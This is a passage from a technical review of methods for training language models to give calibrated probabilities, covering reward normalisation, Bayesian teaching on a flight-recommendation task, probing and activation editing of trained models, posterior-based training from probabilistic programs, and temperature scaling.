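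When trained with win rates as targets and no reasoning, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model without special training. With the mask, the model kept coherent reasoning that led to its forecast. The main result combines a less noisy target with a change to which tokens the reward affects, so the improvement over ordinary training can't all be due to the target.

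The language model's Brier score was no better than a simple table-based estimator's, and the untrained frontier model matched it. The market did slightly better because it had live information from the game that the others lacked. This illustrates an objection that Bereket and Leskovec raise to training on estimated probabilities. Trainers need good estimates in advance, and a model that learns to reproduce them has little opportunity to become more precise than they are. If past games are sorted only by score, time and field position, a model can't learn from the resulting win rates that an injured quarterback lowers a team's chances. It could learn this from individual outcomes, but it would need many of them.

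### A sampled reward without the division

A reward can also be random because the model samples its answers. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) compared such a reward with a loss computed directly from the model's probabilities. The SanSi model receives a question with a fixed list of options and outputs a probability for each option without writing any text.

Its training targets are mostly not posteriors. At least 82% of the 12,800 training items come from categories in which each question has one correct option, so the target is 100% for that option. Some items lack the evidence needed to answer, and their target gives every option the same probability. For others, the target is the share of human annotators who chose each option. Only one source dataset, Sys1Cal, states exact probabilities in its questions. The comparison therefore tests two ways of training on much the same labels, and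 neither corresponds to a posterior target in the sense used here.

The direct loss was the sum of the cross-entropy and the Brier score. For the alternative, Gan and colleagues began with 200 steps of this loss and then switched to reinforcement learning. The model sampled 32 answers from its own probabilities, and each answer earned

reward = target value of the answer − probability that the model gave it

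If the model gives 60% to the correct option and 40% to a wrong one, it receives a reward of 0.4 for choosing the correct option and −0.4 for choosing the wrong one. At 95% and 5%, the rewards are 0.05 and −0.05, so training raises the model's confidence less as it approaches the target. On a two-option question with missing evidence, the target is 0.5 for each option. A model that gives one option 80% receives a reward of −0.3 when it chooses that option and 0.3 when it chooses the other. On average, this reward changes the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score.

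Gan and colleagues deliberately left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. With only two options, dividing would make rewards of 0.4 and −0.4 equivalent to rewards of 0.05 and −0.05 whenever the model sampled each answer equally often. The rewards would then no longer reflect how far the model's probability was from the target.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Confident answers when evidence was missing |
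|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 72.0% | 0.093 | 17.5% |
| Sampled reward | 71.7% | 0.076 | 21.6% |

The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. The ECE was lower with the sampled reward in all three pairs of runs, but the model trained with that reward more often gave a confident answer when the evidence was missing. Sampling itself is unlikely to have improved the ECE. The sampled reward follows the Brier score alone, while the direct loss includes the cross-entropy, which penalizes low confidence in a correct answer more heavily than the Brier score does. When Gan and colleagues trained on the cross-entropy without the Brier score, the ECE rose to 0.104, which suggests that the scoring rule accounts for at least part of the difference in ECE.

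### Noise or the algorithm?

Most of the overconfidence in these experiments came from the algorithm. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division but kept the same noisy outcomes, the ECE fell by 99% on the categories and by 88% on the genes. The remaining 0.036 on the genes may not be real miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster could get an ECE of up to about 0.03 by chance on a test of about 1,400 questions. A noise-free target could therefore have lowered the ECE only slightly more.

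Noise matters more when examples are few. Bereket and Leskovec had about 500 outcomes for each category, enough to estimate any rate to within about 0.02. On the genes they had roughly 6,000 training examples and went through them many times. Levy had only 512 problems, so noise alone could explain why the model did not improve on format-only training. The division may explain why the model scored slightly below format-only training, if that small difference is real. The 0.10 advantage of the known answers over the random outcomes therefore can't be split precisely between the two causes.

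More training distinguishes the effect of noise from the effect of the division. Additional outcomes average out the noise, so a model affected only by noise should keep improving. With the division, additional training makes the forecasts more extreme, as happened in *AlphaBet* and on the categories. Measuring the value of known probabilities by themselves would require training the same language model separately on known probabilities and on sampled outcomes, without the division, and varying the number of examples. Neither Levy nor Bereket and Leskovec ran that experiment. Levy always used the division, and Bereket and Leskovec never trained on the rates they knew.

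## Supervised training on a Bayesian assistant's recommendations

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the flaw in GRPO because the model copies a given answer, so there is no reward to divide. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) used it to train language models to recommend flights to simulated travelers. Some models learned from the travelers' true choices, and others from the guesses of a program that applies Bayes' rule. Although many of the guesses were wrong, the models trained on them predicted the travelers' choices better than the models trained on the true choices.

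### The flight task

The language model acts as a booking assistant for one traveler over five rounds. In each round it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The traveler then says which flight they prefer. Their preferences never change, and the model has to infer them from the choices.

Behind the text, each flight is a list of four numbers between 0 and 1, and each traveler is a list of four weights. A weight can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 0 means that price doesn't matter. The traveler picks the flight with the highest reward:

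reward = Σⱼ (weight on feature j) × (value of feature j)

The weights have 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations, or 624 without the traveler who is indifferent to everything. These travelers never choose against their preferences, unlike the traveler in the second section.

A program called the Bayesian Assistant supplies the guesses. It starts with equal probability on all 624 travelers. After each choice, it rules out every traveler who would have chosen differently and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. To recommend a flight, it averages the weights of the remaining travelers and picks the flight with the highest reward under those averages.

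### One update by hand

Suppose only duration and price matter, and there are five possible travelers. Flight A is slow and cheap (duration 0.9, price 0.1), flight B is in between (0.5 and 0.4), and flight C is fast and expensive (0.1 and 0.9). The last three columns give each traveler's reward for each flight:

| Traveler cares about | Weight on duration | Weight on price | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
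| Price only | 0 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| Mostly price | −0.5 | −1 | −0.55 | −0.65 | −0.95 |
| Both equally | −1 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Mostly duration | −1 | −0.5 | −0.95 | −0.70 | −0.55 |
| Duration only | −1 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Average | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.70 | −0.63 | −0.70 |

The assistant recommends B, which has the highest average reward. The traveler chooses A. Only the first two travelers would have chosen A, so each now has a probability of 50%, and the average weights become −0.25 on duration and −1 on price.

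The next three flights are D (duration 0.8, price 0.2), E (0.2 and 0.4) and F (0.5 and 0.8). Their expected rewards are −0.40, −0.45 and −0.925, so the assistant recommends D. A traveler who cares only about price also prefers D, but one who cares mostly about price prefers E, which would make the assistant's recommendation reasonable but wrong. Once the traveler chooses, the assistant knows which of the two it is dealing with.

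In the first round, B has the highest average reward, but only one in five travelers would choose it, while two would choose A and two would choose C. The assistant recommends the option with the highest expected reward, but the researchers score it on how often its recommendation matches the traveler's choice. Its accuracy is therefore not a strict upper limit, although Qiu and colleagues treat it as one.

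Five rounds are not enough to identify all 624 travelers, because five choices among three flights can sort them into at most 3⁵ = 243 groups. Some pairs of travelers always choose alike because one's weights are double the other's, but treating each such pair as one traveler still leaves 544 with different preferences.

### Untrained models and people

After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

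| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The smallest models barely did better than chance and hardly improved over four more rounds. The 720 human participants, who worked with a sample of 48 travelers, improved more than most models but still performed far worse than the Bayesian Assistant. When they had little evidence, the participants tended to pick the cheapest flight. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), written by two of the researchers, describes the same habit in untrained language models.

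Qiu and colleagues tried to improve Gemma 2 9B's performance with step-by-step reasoning, flights written as plain numbers, and 30 rounds instead of five, but none of these made a real difference. Even when they put the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities for the traveler's preferences into the prompt, Gemma's accuracy was only 38%. Gemma therefore had trouble applying preferences to three new flights, not just inferring them. Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap with movie ratings. When Qiu and colleagues instead asked Gemma to rate the traveler's preferences from 1 to 5 and had a program use the ratings to choose a flight, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%.

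All of these models are old, and none was trained to reason at length. Newer models that reason at length or run code might need much less help with this task.

### Guesses against true choices

For training, the researchers generated ten conversations with each of the 624 travelers, or 6,240 in total. In "oracle teaching", every recommendation in the conversation is the flight that the traveler goes on to choose. In "Bayesian teaching", the recommendations come from the Bayesian Assistant. The model learns to reproduce the recommendations by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which took about an hour per model on four GPUs. Each cell below gives the accuracy after one round and after five:

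| Model | Untrained | Trained on true choices | Trained on the assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

After one round, the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses were within three points of the assistant's 58%. They then fell behind, gaining 13 to 19 points over the next four rounds while the assistant gained 23. They made the same recommendation as the assistant about 80% of the time, significantly more often than the models trained on true choices.

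This test used new flights, but all 624 sets of traveler preferences had appeared in training. It therefore doesn't show how the models handle travelers with preferences they weren't trained on.

The method of fine-tuning mattered less than the labels. LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, brought Gemma to 70%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the assistant's guess to a random alternative, brought it to 66%. Both exceed the 61% that Gemma reached with full fine-tuning on true choices.

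### Why a guess can teach better than the truth

In the worked example, the two remaining travelers have had identical conversations by the time flights D, E and F appear. One traveler's true choice is D and the other's is E, and the model can't predict from the conversation which it will be. The Bayesian assistant guesses D for both, so the model can learn a rule that produces that guess.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) named this problem the imitation gap, which arises when a teacher acts on information that the student can't see. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) derives a resulting limit for models that decide which measurement to take next. If the same visible evidence leads the teacher to different actions, the student can do no better than predict the most common one. In the flight example, no student could match the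 true choices more than half the time. However, the same paper found that imitating a teacher with privileged information works well in its setting.

Like other outcome targets, true choices should work in the long run. In the example, they would teach the model to give D and E 50% each. A model that learned such probabilities and always recommended the most likely flight would be at least as accurate as the Bayesian Assistant. The advantage of training on the Assistant's guesses must therefore come from something about this particular training, such as its limited size.

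Noise may be part of the reason that training on the user's true choices works less well than training on the assistant's guesses. The 6,240 conversations contain 31,200 recommendations, and the assistant's guess differs from the true choice in about 40% of them. A model trained on true choices has to average out these differences. Qiu and colleagues report that adding more conversations brought no significant improvement. If the same is true of training on true choices, noise can't be the whole explanation.

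The conversations also differ. In oracle teaching, the recommendation is always right, so the traveler always confirms it. When the model makes a mistake in the test, the traveler replies that the recommendation was incorrect and names another flight. That reply never appears in the fine-tuning data built from true choices, but it appears thousands of times in the data built from guesses. Researchers could separate this effect from the quality of the labels by leaving the assistant's wrong guesses in the conversation and training the model to predict the true choice at each step. Qiu and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

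The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations. One was that occasional wrong answers help by keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. To test this, they trained Gemma on true choices but replaced 40% of them with randomly chosen wrong flights. Accuracy after five rounds was only 45%, so the assistant's mistakes help only because they follow from the evidence.

The other explanation was that Gemma learned how common each kind of traveler was from the assistant's uniform prior. To test this, the researchers gave the assistant a wrong prior and retrained Gemma on its guesses. Gemma's accuracy was 76% with the uniform prior, 71% with a prior taken from its own expectations about travelers, and 66% with the reverse of those expectations. Even the guesses of an assistant with a badly wrong prior taught Gemma more than the true choices did. A few rounds of evidence correct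 much of the error in a prior, as in the example of 40 coin flips, and the model can still learn the updating rule.

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that also chooses which questions to ask. Making the program's approximate inference more exact didn't consistently improve the trained model, but having the program choose informative questions rather than random ones did help.

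### More features, hotels and shopping

Qiu and colleagues next changed the task without retraining the models. They first described flights by two to eight features instead of four, adding details such as layover time and the number of bags. Eight features allow 390,624 kinds of traveler, so the researchers tested a random sample of up to 1,000. Both kinds of training still helped considerably, and training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses still helped more. The models' performance relative to the Bayesian Assistant declined only moderately as the number of features grew.

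They then replaced flights with hotels and with real products from an online shopping simulator. The table gives accuracy after five rounds, with a reference point in the last column. The reference is the Bayesian Assistant for hotels and, for products, the same model trained directly on shopping conversations.

| Task | Model | Untrained | Trained on true flight choices | Trained on flight guesses | Reference |
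|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task. Hotels also have four features, guests have the same 624 sets of weights, and the prompt has almost the same wording. Even so, Gemma's score fell ten points from flights to hotels, while the Bayesian Assistant's did not fall. Part of what Gemma had learned was evidently specific to flights.

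Shopping is a more demanding test. Each product has a title and a long description, and a shopper might want a shirt that is machine washable or a bed made of solid wood. The possible preferences are hard to list in full, so there is no Bayesian Assistant for this task. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses about flights closed 48% to 68% of the gap between the untrained models and those trained on shopping. The advantage over training on true choices was smaller and less consistent than before, and for Qwen it was not statistically significant.

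After one round of shopping, Gemma trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses already led the untrained model by 13 points, and the lead grew to 19 by the fifth round. The early lead may reflect better use of the first choice. It could also come from practice at comparing three options and answering in the required form.

The tests cover different subjects but pose much the same problem, although Van Steenkiste and Linzen write that the skills carried over to "entirely different domains". In every test, a user with fixed preferences chooses among three options for five rounds. The user says after each recommendation whether it was right, and the model has to predict the next choice. None of the tests requires the model to estimate the probability of an event or to use another kind of evidence, such as test results or past frequencies.

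Li and colleagues tested transfer between less similar tasks: working out hidden logic circuits, recommending films and guessing a secret word. Training on two of the tasks transferred little to the third, even though the same Bayesian method had produced the training examples for all three. The contrast with Qiu and colleagues' results suggests that transfer depends more on a shared task structure than on a shared method of inference.

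### When the users are people

Simulated travelers always follow their preferences, but when Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose among flights, only 60% of the choices matched the stated preferences. All the models and the Bayesian Assistant did worse with these people than with simulated travelers, since many of the choices were impossible to predict.

Untrained models started well with these users, because most people like cheap flights and a model can assume that without evidence. But only the trained models improved over the rounds. Those trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses consistently beat those trained on true choices, although they beat the untrained models in only some model families.

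The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses also beat the assistant itself. Its generative model assumes that users never make mistakes. If a traveler who cares only about price carelessly picks E over D in the worked example, the assistant permanently rules out the right answer. The language models imitated the assistant imperfectly and were apparently less rigid. In a simulation where travelers sometimes made the wrong choice, Gemma trained on guesses did better than the assistant at error rates between 10% and 60%.

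### Inside the trained models

A model can match the assistant's recommendations without computing them the same way. For example, it might just count how often the traveler took the cheapest flight. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore studied the activity inside Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly the three versions of Gemma 2 9B. They looked at the fifth recommendation, for which a model can use the traveler's four earlier choices.

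Gemma trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the assistant in 84% of conversations, compared with 69% for Gemma trained on true choices. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either rate. Bayes' rule requires that order not matter, but a model that ignored the choices altogether would also pass this test, so the researchers replaced some of the traveler's choices with random ones. One random choice had no significant effect. Three reduced the odds of agreeing with the assistant by about a third, which for the model trained on guesses means a drop from 84% to about 77%. The researchers had expected a drop because contradictory choices leave the assistant uncertain.

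The two models also made different kinds of mistakes. When the model trained on guesses disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its third. For the model trained on true choices, the figures were 48% and 26%. If a model weighs the flights roughly as the assistant does, one would expect its mistakes to be near misses, but behavior alone can't show how the model reaches its answers.

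#### Reading beliefs from the middle layers

The researchers next used linear probes at each layer to predict the assistant's probability distribution over each of the traveler's four weights. Up to layer 15 of 42, the probes did no better than a uniform distribution. Between layers 17 and 25, their predictions improved sharply. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assistant's distribution fell to about 0.25 in the model trained on the assistant's guesses and 0.40 in the one trained on true choices. A uniform distribution has a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature, and the untrained model stayed close to that.

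These results show that training put information about the traveler's preferences into the network in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. A probe's accuracy in recovering the belief in a given conversation didn't predict how closely the model's probabilities for the three flights matched the assistant's.

#### Changing the beliefs

Tsvilodub and colleagues altered this information to test whether the model uses it. For each feature and direction, such as a strong preference for short flights, they averaged the network's activity over the 500 training conversations in which the assistant assigned that preference the highest probability. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the network's activity during a new conversation. The edit covered eight layers and 33 tokens, starting with the traveler's reply in the fourth round.

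If the model relies on the belief, it should change its recommendation whenever the assistant would do so with the new belief, and otherwise keep it. The assistant would change its recommendation in 31–38% of the conversations. The researchers calculated the share of correct responses separately for the two groups of conversations and averaged them, so a model that never changes its mind scores 0.5. They also put each model's belief patterns into the other:

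| Model edited | With its own patterns | With the other model's patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on guesses | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Trained on true choices | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The 0.77 is good evidence that the recommendation depends on the edited activity. A random pattern of the same size changed almost nothing, so disruption alone can't explain the result. However, the patterns may carry more than a belief, because conversations with travelers who love short flights have other things in common. In preliminary tests, editing only four tokens had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the belief is spread over many positions in the text.

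The score of 0.52 is weaker evidence that the other model doesn't use its beliefs, because the researchers chose the layers and tokens that worked best for the model trained on guesses. The other model might encode its beliefs in different layers or tokens.

The exchange that raised the score from 0.52 to 0.61 is more informative than the one that lowered it from 0.77 to 0.61, because the drop could simply mean that one network's patterns don't fit well into another. The rise happened despite any such mismatch, so the imported beliefs must contain something useful that the receiving model's own patterns lack. But the score stayed well below 0.77, which suggests that the models also differ in how they turn beliefs into recommendations.

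#### From belief to recommendation

In another experiment on that last step, the researchers had a program choose the flight by applying the assistant's rule to the beliefs that the probes had read from a model. If the program's choices match the assistant's much more often than the model's do, the model isn't fully using the information it has encoded.

| Model | Training | Model's own agreement with the assistant | Agreement when a program uses its decoded beliefs |
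|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Guesses | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | True choices | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Guesses | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | True choices | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Guesses | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | True choices | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training on guesses makes a model "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow". This describes Gemma and Llama well, but Qwen's recommendations fall about as far short of its beliefs after training on guesses as after training on true choices, and editing its beliefs had almost no effect on its recommendations. Even for Gemma, the 0.86 is only a lower bound on what its beliefs allow, since the probes may have missed some of them.

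The researchers also asked whether the model updates its belief after every round, as the assistant does, or combines all the evidence at the end. Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way. They blocked the flow of information between parts of the conversation so that the model could use only one method. Gemma's agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when it could only combine the evidence at the end, and to 0.56 when it could only update after every round. It therefore seems to rely more on combining the evidence at the end, but neither method alone accounts for its full performance. How the network combines the choices into a belief remains unknown.

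### A recommendation is not a probability

The training label in Bayesian teaching is a single flight. Zhang and colleagues note this when contrasting it with their own method, which trains on whole distributions and uses the flight task as one of its external tests. The label is a decision computed from the posterior rather than the posterior itself. In the worked example, the assistant recommends D when D and E are equally likely, and it would also recommend D if it were certain of D. A model that imitated it perfectly would put 100% on D in both cases.

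The model still learns some of the assistant's uncertainty. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the three flights and compared this with how close the flights were by the assistant's estimates. The correlation was 0.61 for Gemma trained on guesses and 0.30 for Gemma trained on true choices. This is probably because close decisions are harder to imitate. When two flights have nearly the same expected reward, a small error in the estimated weights changes the recommendation, so the model can't predict it with confidence.

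A model could match the assistant's probabilities closely and still be poorly calibrated about what the traveler will choose. In these comparisons, the assistant's probabilities come from a softmax, a formula that makes each flight's probability proportional to exp(β × expected reward), where β controls how strongly the formula favors the best flight. For D, E and F, with β = 1, the softmax gives 39%, 37% and 23%. The posterior gives 50%, 50% and 0%, because neither of the remaining travelers would choose F.

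Combining the two studies gives a rough check of calibration. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests, Gemma's average probability for the flight it recommended was 74% after training on guesses and 72% after training on true choices. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the model trained on guesses predicted the traveler's choice 76% of the time, and the model trained on true choices did so 61% of the time. Gemma's confidence thus seems to have been about right on average after training on guesses and too high after training on true choices. But the figures come from different conversations, and matching averages are a weak form of calibration. Neither study reports an ECE or a Brier score.

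Trainers can also include the assistant's beliefs in the labels. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma to state the traveler's most probable preferences instead of recommending flights. When a program chose the flight from Gemma's ratings of the preferences, accuracy rose to 79%, compared with 72% after training on recommendations. But Gemma's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training on both kinds of label gave 79% and 78% on these two measures, close to the assistant's 81%. The preference labels were single best guesses rather than distributions.

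Li and colleagues had their model write a summary of the teacher's beliefs before each action. This made little difference in the circuit task, where the model mostly reads the answer directly from the replies to its questions. It solved 93% of the puzzles with written beliefs and 92% without them. Written beliefs helped much more with film recommendations. Models trained only on actions asked useful questions but failed to turn the replies into good recommendations. With written beliefs, the recommended film ranked on average in the top 10% of the user's options, compared with about the middle for the untrained model and the top 7% for the teacher. Some of that gain may come from having more text in which to calculate, because the model also wrote a score for every film before choosing one.

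## Supervised training on full posteriors from probabilistic programs

In Program-based Posterior Training (PPT), Zhang and colleagues use a whole posterior as the training label instead of a single recommendation. The trained models are much less overconfident on standard benchmarks, even though the training stories have little in common with the benchmark questions. But a simple adjustment to the probabilities of a model without this training achieves most of the improvement, so it is unclear how much the models learned about reasoning under uncertainty and how much they just became less sure of everything.

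### From a story to a target

In PPT, a language model first writes a short story that contains three or four results and four queries. Zhang and colleagues' prompt includes a sports example about synchronized diving, in which Jamie wins two rounds with Gale and one with Avery, then loses a round with Cameron. The four queries are where Jamie's skill would rank among 100 random athletes, how difficult a dive Jamie's team attempted in the third round, who would win a future round, and by how much.

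A language model then lists the hidden quantities and writes a program in Pyro, a probabilistic programming language based on Python. PPT extends a method from Wong and colleagues, whose tug-of-war program shows the typical structure. The program draws a strength for each athlete and an effort level for each match, combines the two into a pulling force, and adds up the forces for each team. Given the match results, an inference algorithm then computes a posterior for each query.

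A simplified version of the diving story shows what such a posterior looks like. Suppose Jamie competes alone, each opponent is a new, randomly chosen athlete, and the more skilled athlete always wins. If Jamie is better than a share u of all athletes, the probability of three wins and one loss is proportional to u³(1 − u). With a uniform prior, the posterior density is 20u³(1 − u). On a scale from 0 to 100, it peaks at 75 and has a mean of about 67.

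The real programs give less extreme estimates, because teammates and luck can also explain a result. In another of Zhang and colleagues' stories, Felix is on the losing team of five in all three challenges. Under the simplified rules, three losses would give him an expected rank of 20, but the program gives 34.

The final step cuts the posterior into K equal bins and matches each bin to the token for a number. If pₖ is the posterior probability of bin k and p̂ₖ is the model's probability for the matching token, the loss is

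L = −Σₖ pₖ log p̂ₖ

With 100 bins, the target for Jamie's rank is about 2.1% on "75", 1.3% on "50" and 0.1% on "20". The loss for three possible predictions is:

| Model's prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| 90% on "70", the rest spread evenly | 6.76 |
| Equal probability on all 100 numbers | 4.61 |
| The posterior itself | 4.24 |

A model that starts with the first prediction can achieve about 85% of the possible improvement by giving every option equal probability. Only the remaining 15% requires using the results in the story. Training on such targets therefore strongly rewards an overconfident model for spreading out its probabilities, whether or not it learns to do inference.

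For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained models on the posterior mean alone, with a target of 100% on "67" in this example. The loss is then no lower for "66" than for "3". The full posterior partly solves this problem by giving neighboring numbers similar probabilities.

### New stories and human judgments

The pipeline produced 14,912 scenarios with 59,633 queries, split about equally among sports, healthcare and a general category. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B using LoRA. To test each model, they averaged the numbers from 0 to 100, weighting each number by the probability the model gave it, and compared the result with the program's answer.

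Before training, Llama put much of its probability on multiples of ten. PPT made its distributions more like the program's and substantially reduced its average error. The improvement extended to stories with motifs missing from the training data. A motif specifies how often the central player wins, whether that player's teammates change, and whether the teams rotate.

In a more detailed check, the researchers edited one story step by step to make a player named Jamal look stronger each time. Both the trained and the untrained model raised their estimates of his strength, but the untrained model's estimates leveled off near the end. The trained model's estimates kept rising by one or two points per step and stayed closer to the program's.

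Llama also improved on healthcare stories after training only on sports, though the healthcare example in the paper is much like a sports tournament. Two doctors' patients form groups of seven, and in each "episode" one group responds better than another. Insulin sensitivity replaces athletic skill, and missed meals replace effort. Success on such stories shows that the model can apply what it learned when the vocabulary changes, but interpreting a real test result would require a different kind of inference.

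Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than untrained Llama on these stories, even though it is much larger. This may be due more to the test than to Gemini. The stories leave open how much skill varies and how much luck matters, and the score measures how far a model's answers are from those implied by one program's assumptions. Gemini could have reasoned well from different assumptions and still scored poorly.

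Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama's answers with human judgments, which came from outside the pipeline. Wong and colleagues had asked people similar questions about sports stories and had them give five answers to each question to express their uncertainty. On held-out sports stories, the R² between people's average answers and Llama's was 0.509 before training and 0.775 after. R² here is the squared correlation, so the correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.88. Wong and colleagues' own programs had an R² of 0.769.

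The participants had not seen the programs, so this result suggests that the programs' assumptions about sports are reasonable. But consistent differences in scale don't affect a correlation, and people's answers may be wrong. The comparison also covers only sports, where the assumptions are easiest to agree on.

### Transfer to other benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues next tested the models on OpenEstimate, which asks for statistics about jobs, companies and health. Llama's mean error fell about 20%, from 29.0 to 23.3, and its NLL fell from 7.09 to 4.53. Qwen's NLL fell from 6.91 to 3.86.

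The estimates may have become more accurate because training helped the models use what they know about the world, but flattening alone could also have reduced the error. Suppose the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100 is 40 and a model puts all its probability on 90, for an error of 50. If it spreads half of that probability evenly over the scale, its average moves to 70 and its error falls to 30, without any new knowledge. If OpenEstimate's answers used the same scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100 as the training data, equal probability on every number would give an NLL of about 4.6. Llama's 4.53 is barely better than that, while Qwen's 3.86 is clearly better.

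The other tests were multiple-choice. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and ARC-Challenge covers school science. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. The researchers also used the flight task. The table gives Llama's results before and after training on full posteriors:

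| Benchmark | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight task | 37.8% → 39.3% | 2.91 → 1.25 | 0.467 → 0.218 |
| MMLU | 60.0% → 61.2% | 1.69 → 1.01 | 0.281 → 0.112 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.2% → 43.2% | 3.49 → 1.78 | 0.462 → 0.275 |
| HellaSwag | 63.6% → 66.8% | 1.26 → 0.88 | 0.196 → 0.064 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.6% → 79.6% | 0.98 → 0.61 | 0.158 → 0.058 |
| WinoGrande | 54.5% → 58.1% | 1.15 → 0.80 | 0.289 → 0.094 |

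Training on full posteriors made Llama much better calibrated on every benchmark and slightly more accurate. Training on posterior means helped less. On MMLU, for example, it lowered the NLL to 1.27 and the ECE to 0.216, but accuracy fell to 59.5%. The mean-trained model did better on only one figure in the table, the ECE on HellaSwag (0.060). Both models trained on the same stories and in the same answer format, so exposure to these can't by itself explain the advantage of full posteriors.

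### Temperature scaling

Much of this improvement is available without training the model at all. Temperature scaling divides a model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, by a single number T. If the original probabilities are πₖ, the new ones are

πₖ(T) = πₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ πⱼ^(1/T)

A value of T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a value below 1 makes them more extreme. For a question with three options:

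| Temperature | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Trainers usually choose the T that minimizes the NLL on a set of questions with known answers. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, at the best temperature, the average NLL expected under the model's own probabilities equals the actual average NLL. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used such a parameter in 1958 to test whether forecasts were calibrated.

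Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017, after finding that modern networks were often overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their experiments, the negative log-likelihood on new images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A network can thus become less calibrated as it becomes more accurate, and a single temperature often corrects most of the miscalibration.

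A fair comparison between two models should therefore include their results after temperature scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) argues that differences in overall confidence can otherwise hide other differences in calibration. Zhang and colleagues report such results for Llama on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | NLL, untrained, scaled | NLL, PPT | NLL, PPT, scaled | ECE, untrained, scaled | ECE, PPT | ECE, PPT, scaled |
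|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.76 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.245 | 0.275 | 0.223 |
| HellaSwag | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.051 |
| WinoGrande | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.126 | 0.094 | 0.080 |

Temperature scaling alone gives a lower ECE than PPT alone on three of the five benchmarks. Across all five, it also achieves between 79% and 95% of the NLL reduction from using both methods together. On MMLU, for example, the two together reduce NLL by 0.73, and temperature scaling alone reduces it by 0.68.

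Zhang and colleagues reply that PPT and temperature scaling add to each other. With temperature scaling, the PPT model has a lower NLL than the untrained model on all five benchmarks and a lower ECE on four. They conclude that PPT models have "more deeply internalized uncertainty" than rescaling can provide.

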